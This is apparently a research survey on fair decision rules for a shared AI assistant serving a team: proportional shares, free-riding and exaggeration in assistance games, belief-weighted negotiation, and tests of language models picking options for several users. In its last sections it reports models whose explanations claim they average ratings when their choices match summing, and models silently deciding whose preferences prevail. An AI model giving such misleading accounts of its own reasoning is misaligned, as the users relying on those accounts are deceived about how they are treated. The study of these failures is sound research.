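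Choosing slot A every week gives Eli only 10 points. This schedule fails even a weaker test, proportionality up to one issue, which requires that each member could reach their share if one decision were changed in their favor. Changing one week to C would bring Eli to 19 points, one short of Eli's share.

A group can't always give everyone their full share. If two people want different restaurants and will eat out only once, one of them must miss out. Conitzer and colleagues therefore define the round-robin share, the value a member is guaranteed if people take turns settling one decision each and that member always goes last. For a team of five, the calculation ranks the decisions by how much the member's favorite option is worth in each, from most to least, and adds up the fifth, tenth, fifteenth and so on of those values.

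If Eli's best slot is worth 10 every week, the proportional share and the round-robin share over ten weeks are both 20. If it is worth 10 in three important weeks but only 2 in the other seven, the proportional share is 8.8 and the round-robin share is only 4, because the others might settle all three important weeks before Eli's turn.

Taking turns always gives each person their round-robin share and satisfies proportionality up to one issue, but it can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Leximin, applied to the totals after rescaling so that each person's round-robin share equals 1, also guarantees that share, and it never chooses an outcome when another would be better for everyone. The Nash rule also avoids such outcomes and satisfies proportionality up to one issue, but it guarantees only a fraction of the round-robin share, which is one-fifth in a team of five. In the example,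 it gives Eli 45 points, far more than this guarantee requires.

### Guaranteed shares for groups

Two or three peripheral members who want similar things have a claim to more than one turn each. Research on temporal voting, in which the same people make a series of decisions, aims to give every such group its fair share of influence without requiring its members to register as a group.

Under one standard, proportional justified representation, if a group makes up a fraction α of the members and could agree on an option in a fraction β of the rounds, the result must have the approval of at least one of its members in a fraction α × β of all rounds, rounded down to a whole number of rounds. A single person counts as a group, so over ten weeks the standard entitles Eli to two wins, which is exactly what the 1/(1 + past wins) rule produces.

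Because the standard counts any decision that satisfies "at least one of its members", a group can receive its full share while each member is satisfied less often. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) describe two voters out of four who share an acceptable option in all eight rounds. As half the voters, they are owed four rounds. The standard is met even if two of those rounds please only the first voter and two please only the second, so that each is satisfied twice. A stricter standard, extended justified representation, requires at least one member of the group to be satisfied in all four.

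Chandak and colleagues showed that a rule based on the work of the mathematician Phragmén meets the weaker standard while deciding one round at a time. Each decision creates one unit of "load", which the rule spreads over people who support the winning option. In later rounds, the rule favors options whose supporters have carried little load so far. A rule can meet the stricter standard if all preferences are known in advance, but no rule can always meet it when preferences are revealed round by round.

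In one of their examples, three of eight voters agree for the first ten of sixteen rounds and then want different things. The tested method gives the majority its choice in the first ten rounds. When the three get their turn, no single option pleases them all, and each ends up with two wins when one of them should have had three. A team assistant faces the same risk if it postpones what it owes to a few members whose schedules are about to diverge.

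Chandak and colleagues proved that if the standard let groups qualify with slightly fewer members, some sets of preferences would leave no schedule that satisfied every group, even with perfect foresight. The standard also rounds down what each group is owed, so over ten weeks, one person in a team of eleven or more is owed nothing.

Proportionality also doesn't ensure that anyone is reasonably satisfied, because it only divides influence over decisions. Eight weeks of A and two of C give Eli exactly a fifth of the wins, but Eli averages 2.8 points a week while each colleague averages 8.

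### What the guarantees cost

In Eli's example, choosing A every week produces 40 approvals over ten weeks. Giving Eli two weeks of C reduces this to 34, a loss of 15%. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) studies how large such losses can be in the worst case. The loss shrinks as decisions accumulate under the weakest standard, which promises a qualifying group just one win, but it can persist under stronger standards. Over 50 weeks, one win for Eli would reduce the team's approvals by 1.5%, while a full proportional share would still reduce them by 15%.

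The best schedule can also be hard to compute. *Temporal Elections* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2024) shows that maximizing total approvals is easy, but maximizing the worst-off member's number of wins is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Conitzer and colleagues proved the same about finding any plan that gives everyone their round-robin share and can't be changed to help one member without hurting another. This hardly matters over ten weeks with three possible slots each week, because a computer can try all 59,049 schedules. A full year has more than 10²⁴ schedules, which is too many to try.

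Checking a schedule can be hard too, because the number of possible groups doubles with each new member. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026), which opens with the example of an AI assistant planning a week of activities, gives a stronger standard that is easy to check. The core of the check starts with everyone who has fewer wins than some level. For each week, it counts how many of them a single option could have pleased, then adds up the counts and divides by the size of the team. If the result is above the level, the schedule has shortchanged someone in that group.

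If the team chooses A every week, Eli is the only person with less than one win. Some option could have pleased Eli in all ten weeks, and 10 / 5 = 2 is more than 1, so the schedule fails. The method needs everyone's preferences for the whole period, which an assistant rarely has when it plans ahead but could have when it reviews the past quarter.

### New members, absences and unequal decisions

Most of these proofs assume a fixed group whose members always take part. Lackner leaves open how rules should treat newcomers, and the 1/(1 + past wins) rule shows why this is difficult. Suppose four colleagues have 39 wins each when a fifth person joins and disagrees with them. If the newcomer starts with no wins, they have a weight of 1 against the others' combined 0.1 and get their way for nine weeks in a row. Starting the newcomer at 39 wins is worse, because they then lose for 121 weeks. Resetting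 everyone to zero avoids both outcomes but cancels what the team owes to existing members.

Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, found that when some voters miss rounds, losing streaks get longer and influence becomes less equal. They then trained a separate model on each voter's preferences to vote in that person's absence. With these stand-ins, the fairness measures typically did not differ significantly from those under full participation. They note that sparse or noisy data can make a stand-in less accurate. The members with the fewest recorded choices, who may need a stand-in most, could therefore get the least accurate one.

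Counting wins also treats every decision as equally important. An assistant could let Eli choose the time of two short check-ins, give his colleagues the eight planning meetings, and still report that Eli received a fair share. Lackner suggests deciding in favor of members for whom an issue is critical, then giving priority later to those who yielded. That works only if members are honest about what is critical. Lackner also discusses Alessandra Casella's storable votes, which let people save votes from minor decisions to use on major ones. Because a vote used now is not available later, people have a reason not to call everything important. But members then have to plan when to use their votes, and a busy part-timer may do this badly.

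### Members who exaggerate their losses

If the assistant gives more weight to members who lost earlier decisions, members have a reason to appear to have lost. Someone who likes an option that is sure to win can withhold approval, enjoy the result and still have the assistant record a loss. Researchers call this free-riding.

Suppose everyone honestly finds B acceptable, so B wins every week and Eli gets 60 points. Eli then starts approving only C. If ties go to B, the assistant books B eight times and C twice, and Eli's total rises to 68 while each colleague's falls from 70 to 64. If ties go to A instead, A replaces B and Eli's total falls to 28. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) shows that it can be computationally hard to predict whether free-riding will help the person who tries it, which may discourage people from trying. This difficulty offers little protection in a small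 team with stable habits, where a member can see what happens instead of calculating it.

Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, know of no rule that is both strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting, and more than trivially proportional. They show that under several rules, including the one based on Phragmén's work, nobody can gain in a round by misreporting in that round. Free-riding is still possible because its benefit comes in later rounds.

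Taking turns is fully strategy-proof, because a person's report matters only on their own turn, when they have no reason to lie. Borodin and Lueger proved that it also comes arbitrarily close to proportional justified representation as the number of rounds grows. The drawback is small for Eli's team, where everyone gets two points less over ten weeks than they would with six weeks of A and four of B. It is larger when good compromises are available, and a team whose members trust each other may prefer a rule that can select those compromises.

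### What an assistant could log

An assistant that keeps records can at least show a team whether someone keeps losing. Several measures exist, and each misses something. In the table, a loss is a week when a member gave the booked slot a score below 6.

| Plan | Lowest average score | Longest losing streak | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A every week | 1.0 | 10 | 0.84 |
| A eight times, C in weeks 5 and 10 | 2.8 | 4 | 0.92 |
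| B every week | 6.0 | 0 | 0.997 |

The lowest running satisfaction is the average score so far of whichever member is doing worst. It is easy to understand and shows who that member is. But members who score everything low distort it, as they do the worst-off rule, and after a year of good weeks it barely changes in a bad month. An average over the last ten or twelve decisions changes faster.

The longest losing streak detects that bad month. However, a single trivial win ends a streak, so a member who loses nine decisions out of ten may never have a streak longer than nine. The length of a streak also doesn't measure how much each loss mattered.

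Jain's fairness index, which engineers use to judge how evenly a computer network shares its capacity, summarizes the whole team in one number. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' totals, then:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²))

The index is 1 when all totals are equal and 1/n when one of n people gets everything. For A every week, it is 370² divided by 5 × 32,500, or 0.84, which is high given that Eli gets a ninth of what each colleague gets. If a team of twenty gives nineteen people the same total and one person nothing, the index is 0.95. The index doesn't identify who is losing out, and it equals 1 even if everyone is equally badly off. It also depends on the period, because a fair rotation looks unequal in any one week, so the assistant should calculate the index from totals instead of averaging its weekly values.

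Lackner's two measures track influence instead of satisfaction. Quota compliance compares each member's wins with a quota based on how many people share their views. In each round, a member's quota grows by the fraction of the team that supports the most popular option the member approves. If Eli approves only C and nobody else approves it, Eli's quota grows by one-fifth a week. A member with unusual needs therefore has a low quota, which the assistant can meet while giving them very little.

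The other measure divides the credit for each winning option equally among its supporters, then compares members' totals using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. Eight weeks of A and two of C scores a perfect 0 because each colleague gets a quarter of the credit for eight decisions and Eli gets all the credit for two, so everyone's total is two. Lackner also constructs a case with a perfect score in which nearly everyone does badly. Each week the group chooses an option that only one member wants, and it is a different member each time, so everyone has equal influence but wins only once.

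All these measures depend on what members tell the assistant. Someone who has stopped asking for better slots has no recorded losses, and someone who has learned to approve whatever the majority wants appears to win every week. A log should therefore also show how often each member stated a preference, and missing answers should be recorded as missing, not as wins.

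## Assistants that must learn what each member wants

The rules described so far start from scores or approvals members have already given, but few teams ever record these. A shared assistant usually has to infer what people want from the meetings they book, the invitations they decline and the drafts they correct. A member can be disadvantaged during this learning, before any rule is applied.

### From one person to several

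An assistance game is a formal model of an assistant that must learn what someone wants. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes the basic version, in which a human and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, a formula that scores how well things go. Only the human knows the formula, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human does. If Ana keeps moving nine o'clock meetings to ten, the assistant can stop offering nine. Ana wants the assistant to learn her preference, so she has a reason to make her choices easy to interpret.

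Most later work has made the assistance game more complex without adding people. Earlier studies typically involved about ten possible sets of preferences, while the environment in *AssistanceZero* has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the preferences of its one human change from round to round.

Serving one person well can harm the people around them. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions, the bystander's actions had less effect on what happened next than they did under a reference assistant. Their office example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The simulated bystanders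 never changed their behavior in response, though real colleagues might.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) developed it in a second paper with the same main title. Each person has a private reward function. The assistant first learns by watching people act, then acts for everyone. In the second paper, it aims to maximize the sum of their rewards.

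In the one-person game, Ana and the assistant have the same goal. With several people, the assistant pursues the group's total reward while Ana still cares about her own, so she may do better by misleading it about what she wants.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Demonstrations work much like votes, because each person picks one way of behaving from a finite list and the assistant turns everybody's behavior into one outcome, perhaps with some randomness. Fickinger and colleagues could therefore apply Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem that, if people's preferences can take any form, every strategy-proof procedure is a random mixture of two types. These are duple procedures, which have only two possible outcomes, and unilateral procedures, which let one person choose from a menu.

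Eli's team could use either type. If the assistant draws a name each week and that person chooses, the long-run result is the same as taking turns, and Eli averages 2.8 points. If it draws two of the three slots at random and holds a majority vote between them, the team gets A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, and Eli averages about 2.7. The Nash and worst-off rules pick B because the scores show that it suits everyone fairly well, and no mixture of these procedures can choose on that basis.

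Drawing a name is also the main example of a strategy-proof procedure in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) calculated that with *k* people giving feedback, no strategy-proof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best attainable average satisfaction, or a fifth in a team of five. That limit describes the worst case. In Eli's team, drawing a name yields an average of 34.8 points a week, against a maximum of 37.

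The theorem doesn't apply if each member likes slots less the further they are from a favorite, which is the simple pattern Black studied. An assistant can then book the median favorite, and nobody gains by lying. Fickinger and colleagues don't rely on this because real tasks often have several good solutions with bad ones in between. Meeting times may fit the pattern better than most tasks, but the median favorite in Eli's team is slot A, so this procedure would give Eli the worst slot every week even though nobody can manipulate it.

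### How exaggeration pays

One common way to learn from behavior is to put everyone's demonstrations into a single dataset and look for one reward function that explains them all. Fickinger and colleagues analyze a method called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which describes behavior by measurable features, such as a meeting's length. It assumes that people tend to choose what they like best but sometimes make mistakes, and it finds the feature weights that make the observed behavior most likely.

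With one demonstration from each of *N* people, the calculation has a simple result:

average features of the learned behavior = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ) / N

Here φ₁ stands for the features of the first person's demonstration, and so on. The assistant ends up imitating the average of the demonstrations.

Suppose Eli's four colleagues each book a 60-minute meeting, and Eli, who joins late at night, books a 30-minute one. The assistant's meetings will then average 54 minutes. A colleague who wants 60 can book a 90-minute meeting instead, which brings the average to exactly 60. In general, a strategic member's best demonstration is the number of members times what they want, minus the sum of everybody else's demonstrations. For Eli, who wants 30 minutes while the others all book 60, this comes to minus 90 minutes, which can't be booked. If the shortest possible meeting is 15 minutes, Eli can lower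 the average only to 51. Any member can exaggerate, but here it works better for a member of the majority, whose preference is closer to the average.

Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect against manipulation. In the first paper's simulation, two people with different tastes guided a robot around a small grid. The second person did best by behaving honestly when their tastes overlapped, but did better by giving a misleading demonstration when they wanted unrelated things.

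The paper's real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Their messages were extreme, which corresponds to exaggeration in the model, and they also sent a great many of them.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial remedy that estimates each person's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature. In the example, the median meeting length is 60 minutes. It stays at 60 if one colleague demonstrates 90 or if Eli demonstrates 15, so neither gains anything by doing so. But it would also be 60 if Eli wanted 5 minutes or 50. The median resists manipulation because it ignores how far an outlier is from everyone else, which is a problem when the outlier is the person who needs protecting. The paper's bound on the method's losses also contains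 a term that shrinks only as more people take part, so more data from the same five people wouldn't remove it.

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the standard method behaves like the Borda count, which selects slot A for Eli's team. Voters can manipulate the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that developers have to consider such incentives when they design how to collect feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the rater disagrees with everyone else and gets their way by overstating a preference about something that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

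Adding an option can also change which of the existing options wins a Borda count, which matters when an assistant drafts the options itself. If three people prefer plan X and two prefer plan Y, X wins by 3 points to 2. Suppose the assistant then adds a slightly worse copy of Y, which everyone ranks just below the original. The three who prefer X now give it two points each and Y one, while the other two give Y two points each and X none. Y wins by 7 points to 6, although everyone's preference between X and Y is the same as before.

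### A member who leaves few traces

Pooling can also hurt a member when everybody is honest. The first paper lets each person supply a different number of demonstrations and puts them all into one dataset. If the assistant imitates the average demonstration, each person's weight is their share of the dataset. Suppose an assistant has 50 observations of Eli's team, 12 from each colleague and 2 from Eli. Eli then has 4% of the weight instead of an equal 20%, and the assistant's meetings would average 58.8 minutes instead of 54.

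This figure is a deduction from the averaging formula, and neither paper reports it. It applies to methods that pool observations without correcting for who supplied them. These weights can arise without anyone choosing them, and they would be hard to spot because the assistant's settings might list all members as equal.

The assistant could correct this by learning a separate reward function for each person and combining them with equal weights, as Fickinger and colleagues also describe. Eli would regain a fifth of the weight. But the assistant would still have only two observations of Eli to learn from, so it might give that full share to a poor guess about what Eli wants, and it would do better to ask Eli directly.

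A separate estimate for each person also requires a record of who did what. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a method given only anonymous choices between pairs of options cannot reliably learn which option has the highest average reward. Suppose a team of five chose A over B about 80% of the time. All five might mildly prefer A, or four might nearly always choose A while the fifth nearly always chooses B. In the second case, B has the higher average reward if the fifth member's preference is strong enough, but an anonymous log would look the same in both cases. Removing names for privacy can therefore hide the information an assistant needs to protect a minority.

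*InitGen* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system that suggests opening questions to users of Xiaobu, a phone assistant with more than 150 million monthly users. Highly active users supplied a disproportionate share of the feedback, so the developers gave less weight to groups of users who click more than average and more weight to groups who click less. In a live test of the full system, the share of suggestions that people clicked rose from 0.95% to 1.61%. These figures are averages over all users, so they don't show whether less active users got better suggestions.

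The formula keeps each group's activity weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Even at those limits, the correction would only raise Eli's share in the example from 4% to about 11%. Capping the weights makes sense when a system serves millions of people and a few odd records could distort it. In a team of five, where each person has a claim to be heard, the cap would leave most of the imbalance in place.

### Demonstrations with real consequences

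Fickinger and colleagues suggest that an assistant should learn from choices whose consequences people have to live with, an arrangement they call "collegial". For example, a team member who books a 90-minute meeting to influence the assistant then has to sit through it. There is no such consequence to filling in a preference form or an ordinary scheduling poll, where members can mark times they could attend as impossible.

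In the model, each person tries to maximize this total:

β × (value of their own demonstration) + (value of what the assistant then does)

The number β measures how much the demonstration matters compared with the assistant's later action. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M* and β is greater than *M*, members do best by demonstrating their preferences honestly under every procedure. A member who pretends to prefer something else loses at least one point in the demonstration, which counts β times, and can gain at most *M* points from the assistant's action.

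On a 10-point scale, a person's own choice would therefore have to matter more than ten times as much as the assistant's. If scores can be fractions, the required β depends on the gap between a person's scores for their favorite and their next choice. With a gap of half a point, β would have to exceed 20. An assistant that watches four meetings and then schedules 48 more has a β of about one-twelfth. Most office assistants act far more often than they watch, so they can't meet the condition for the guarantee.

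Under plurality voting, a voter can sometimes do better by lying about which option they prefer. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters choosing among three options, with ties broken at random and each voter's utilities adding up to 1. Suppose one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options. If that voter votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which gives them 0.33 on average. If they vote for the second option instead, it wins and they get 0.4.

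If the voter also has to live with the option they voted for, and this matters as much as the group's choice (β = 1), honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the voter does better by being honest. A voter with values of 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 would still do better by lying, because they value the second option almost as much as the first. Across all possible sets of utilities, the share that gives a voter a reason to manipulate falls from 1/3 to 1/9. The share among real voters could differ, because their utilities may cluster in any part of the possible range. In the paper's grid simulation, the strategic person became honest only when β was above about 100.

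The remedy also depends on people being free to act on their preferences while the assistant watches. Eli may attend a 3 a.m. call because the others chose the time, and an assistant that treats attendance as approval would wrongly infer that the time suits him. Junior staff and contractors often have less control over their calendars than their colleagues, so their consequential behavior can be a poor guide to what they want even when none of it is strategic.

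Honest choices can also reveal too little. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but an assistant that observes only favorites never sees anyone choose it. Fickinger and colleagues propose that the assistant should carry out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that people move on to their next choice and eventually reveal their full rankings. The assistant then gives each option one point for every first place, half a point for every second place and a third of a point for every third place. Half the time it picks an option with probability proportional to these points, and otherwise it picks at random with every option equally likely.

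For Eli's team, this method would select A about 40% of the time, B 30% and C 29%. Eli would average 5.2 points and each colleague 6.9, which is much more even than under most of the rules above. But learning the rankings could take up to 15 trial meetings, and the team would then have to accept a time the assistant drew by lot.

### Members who expect different things

Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities assumes that people agree about how likely each outcome is. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what a shared assistant should do when they disagree about this. The standard is that its policy should be efficient, or Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

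In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot always to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. Or they could tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the whole cake under this plan, so each values it at 0.9 × 30 = 27.

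No robot with fixed weights would follow the second plan. If Alice's share of the weight is between one-third and two-thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half, and if her share is higher, she always gets the whole cake. An efficient robot has to change the weights as it makes observations. Critch proved that the weight on each person's utility must be proportional to their starting weight times the probability they had given to the robot's observations. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) describes this reweighting as settling a bet.

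Suppose Ana and Eli share an assistant and start with equal weights. For each of five deliveries, Ana puts the probability of on-time arrival at 0.8 and Eli puts it at 0.5. All five arrive on time.

| | Ana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to five on-time deliveries | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 | 0.5⁵ = 0.031 |
| New weight | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The new weights apply to everything the assistant decides, including decisions unrelated to deliveries. If Ana scores the three meeting slots as Eli's colleagues did, the assistant books slot C, Eli's favorite, when the weights are equal. With the weights it has after the fifth delivery, it books slot A, his least favorite.

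Ana's confidence increases her weight only if enough deliveries are on time. If only four had arrived on time, her weight would be 0.72, and with three it would be 0.40, less than she started with.

### Would members accept this deal in advance?

Eli and Ana both have a reason to, by their own estimates. Eli thinks there is a 3% chance that all five deliveries will arrive on time, while Ana puts it at 33%, so each expects the other to lose influence. But the argument depends on assumptions that a real team would seldom meet.

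The most demanding assumption is that people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana talks to the supplier every day and Eli doesn't, Eli should take Ana's estimate as evidence and move towards it, which leaves them little to bet on. Critch acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic when one person has seen things that the other hasn't. Peripheral members often hear the least office news, so under this arrangement they could lose influence over meeting times because they knew less about deliveries.

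Efficiency alone doesn't protect anyone because, as Critch points out, a policy that maximizes one person's utility and ignores the other is also efficient. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights or guarantee that each person does at least as well as they would without the assistant. People may also misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone to get a better deal.

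The deal may not last, either. Desai and colleagues simulated a robot on a frozen lake with two owners who wanted it to reach different places. The first owner believed its moves always succeeded, and the second believed a fifth of them failed. On a lake where every move succeeded, the robot first headed for the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successes. From that point, the second owner's expected reward fell sharply. On a slippery lake, the first failed move reduced the weight given to the first owner's wishes to zero, because that owner had considered failure impossible. Desai and colleagues note that a losing party may be tempted to end the cooperation. An employee usually can't do that and has to keep working with an assistant that no longer gives their wishes much weight.

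A team can avoid these problems by separating forecasts from preferences. The assistant can rely on Ana's better predictions when it plans around deliveries and still give Eli's preferred meeting times as much weight as hers. The team then gives up some bets that both of them might have welcomed, but this seems a small loss because few colleagues would think of gambling with their meeting schedule.

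### When the employer designs the assistant

So far the assistant has served the members' combined interests, however it weighs them, but an employer that pays for an assistant may have other aims. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who have to adjust their plans. Each knows whether local conditions call for more activity or less. Each also privately prefers a stronger or milder response than the firm wants, and both lose out if their plans are too far apart. The assistant has a forecast that determines how large the adjustment should be.

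The assistant first reveals all, some or none of its forecast. The managers then send it reports, which it forwards unchanged, and each manager decides what to do. Nobody can check the reports. When the forecast is high enough, a manager with a mild leaning gains by claiming a strong one, because the other manager then changes their plan in a way that helps the first. Claims about leanings then stop being credible, although in the main version of the model the managers can still report local conditions honestly. A precise forecast helps everyone plan but can make the managers less open with each other.

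The managers value this openness more than the firm does, because a colleague who knows your leaning will partly accommodate it. So if coordinating matters relatively little (a weight below about 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1), the firm's best policy can leave both managers worse off than if they had talked directly without seeing the forecast.

In one of Sinchaisri and Wang's examples, where staying in step has a weight of 0.2, their formulas imply that the firm's expected losses fall by about 0.2% while each manager's rise by about 0.9%. The effect can be larger when managers may disagree with the firm about the direction of the change. In an example with a weight of 0.9, a selective forecast reduced the firm's losses by about 4.9% and raised the managers' by about 3.7%, compared with a full forecast.

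These results come from a model with two people and assume that the managers settle into whichever pattern of reporting suits the firm best. They don't depend on AI, since a human go-between with the same forecast could have the same effect. The model shows that an assistant can favor neither manager, pass on every message accurately, and still make the people who use it worse off.

Changing the order of events can make reports more honest. In one version, managers with a mild leaning stop reporting local conditions honestly if they first learn that the forecast is in the lower half of its range. They have no reason to lie if the assistant collects their reports before revealing which half the forecast is in. An office assistant could likewise ask members what they know before showing them its own assessment.

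Sinchaisri and Wang also consider what happens if the managers can refuse the assistant and go back to talking directly, an outside option that Critch's theorem lacks. If the managers would refuse the firm's preferred policy, the firm has to make the forecast vaguer over a wider range, which keeps the managers' claims about their leanings credible more often. The firm still gains, though less than if the managers couldn't refuse. But the managers have to decide before they learn their own leanings and local conditions, so one of them could agree to the assistant and then find that direct conversation would have served them better.

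## Tests of language models that act for several users

The assistants in assistance games and in Critch's theorem follow a rule that a designer wrote down. A language model has no such rule unless somebody supplies one, but it will still pick a meeting time if a team asks. Researchers then have to work out from its answers whose wishes it favored.

### Who chooses the rule

Du tested three models on 2,000 preference profiles, each containing two people's scores for five options. Half the profiles used random scores from 0 to 10, and half used real film ratings from the public MovieLens collection. In 1,200 of the profiles, the sum rule and the worst-off rule selected different options, as they do for Eli's meeting.

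Each model received every profile with three different requests. In the first, the user asked only for a joint recommendation. In the second, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the third, the user authorized the model to pick a reasonable approach and explain it briefly.

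The models settled the conflict themselves in 93% to 98% of cases when the request didn't mention the approach, and in every case when the user authorized them to decide. When the user kept the decision, a model settled it in only one of 3,600 responses. Almost all the others set out the option each approach would lead to and asked the user to choose between them.

One of the random profiles looked like this:

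| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| The other person | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The sum rule selects C, and the worst-off rule selects D. With authority to decide, GPT-5.6 Sol (from OpenAI) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (from Alibaba) recommended C, which the user had scored at 1. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D. Across all the conflict cases, the models' choices matched the sum rule this often:

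| Model | Random scores, no instruction | Random scores, model authorized | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model authorized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Nearly all the other choices matched the worst-off rule. A team could therefore change how often someone like Eli loses by switching suppliers, without anyone having discussed it. The models can apply either rule. When Du named the rule and gave them 250 of the random profiles, all 1,500 answers were correct.

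However, these percentages don't describe a fixed policy in each model. Repeating an identical request changed the recommended option in 8% of cases for GPT, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude. Presenting the same scores as a choice of restaurant or trip also changed some answers. Eli could therefore get slot A one week and slot B the next from the same scores, but without a planned rotation, Eli would have no guarantee of more good weeks.

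A team can apparently prevent such silent choices by adding one sentence to the assistant's instructions. But the person the models consulted was one of the two people with a stake in the result. In the example, the user gets 4 points from D and only 1 from C, and so has a reason to favor the worst-off rule. In an office, whoever requested the meeting would have that advantage. It would be fairer for the whole team to agree on a rule before anyone has seen the scores.

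Consulting people every time could also annoy them. In another 400 profiles, the two people had different favorites but both rules selected the same option. When the user kept the decision, Claude recommended an option in 65% of these cases, Qwen in 20% and GPT in 1%. Some caution is reasonable because a third rule might select a different option, but a team that has to answer such questions for every meeting may soon tell the assistant to stop asking.

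### Explaining and applying a rule

A team may not be able to learn which rule an assistant uses from its explanations. *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025) tested four families of models, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Phi, on ratings from fictional groups without telling the models which rule to use. Their recommendations tended to resemble those of the sum rule, but in their explanations the models claimed to average the ratings.

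Adding scores and averaging them select the same option if everybody rates every option, but they can select different ones when somebody hasn't answered. Suppose Eli's four colleagues each score one slot 6, and Eli, who is asleep, hasn't scored it yet. All five have scored another slot 5. The second slot has the higher total (25 against 24), but the first has the higher average (6 against 5). An explanation that names the wrong method would mislead the team about what happens to a member who replies late.

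Some explanations gave other reasons. Llama's regularly mentioned how similar the users were, and Mistral's and Phi's often mentioned the diversity of the recommended list.

Even when people specify the rule, a model has to apply it correctly to everyone's ratings. *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity* (2025) measured the size of this task by the number of ratings, which is the number of members times the number of options. Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, was almost perfect up to 80 ratings, and performance generally began to fall at 100. Eli's team has only 15 ratings, but twenty people choosing among five slots would produce 100. Du's newer models made no mistakes, but they combined only ten ratings at a time.

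This problem is easy to avoid, because ordinary software can add up scores or find the lowest one without error. Papachristou, Yang and Hsu (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a scheduling system in which the language model only translates people's constraints into code, and a separate program then finds feasible times. They note that such programs usually give a result without reasons. A team would have to weigh that drawback against the risk that a language model's reasons may not match its result.

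### An early meeting scheduler

Papachristou and colleagues instead let a language model do all the scheduling. They invented a medical start-up whose 34 employees, played by language models, each had private preferences, such as keeping the morning free to take children to school. Over four rounds, the assistant talked to each person separately, proposed times and kept the best one so far.

The best time was the one that left the fewest people with none of their preferences met. Ties went to the time with the highest average satisfaction.

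The tests covered 120 simulated meetings. In groups of three, the final time satisfied 78% of members on average. In groups of five it satisfied 65%, so typically one or two people had none of their preferences met. That was still better than the 49% satisfied by a single round without conversation. Conversation over several rounds also spread satisfaction more evenly, with a Gini coefficient of 0.36, compared with 0.50 for the single round. Further rounds helped less when the assistant also had to respect people's roles and the organizer's attendance requirements.

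These experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo in mid-2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The selection rule would ignore past meetings even with a better model.

In the study, 45 employees of a technology company also judged one simulated three-person meeting, each from the position of one member. After seeing everyone's preferences, those in the first member's position rated the assistant's reasons 4.09 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.06 for those in the third member's position. The groups were small, but the overall average of 3.46 does not show how differently two people affected by the same proposal can see it.

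### Following a ranking of people

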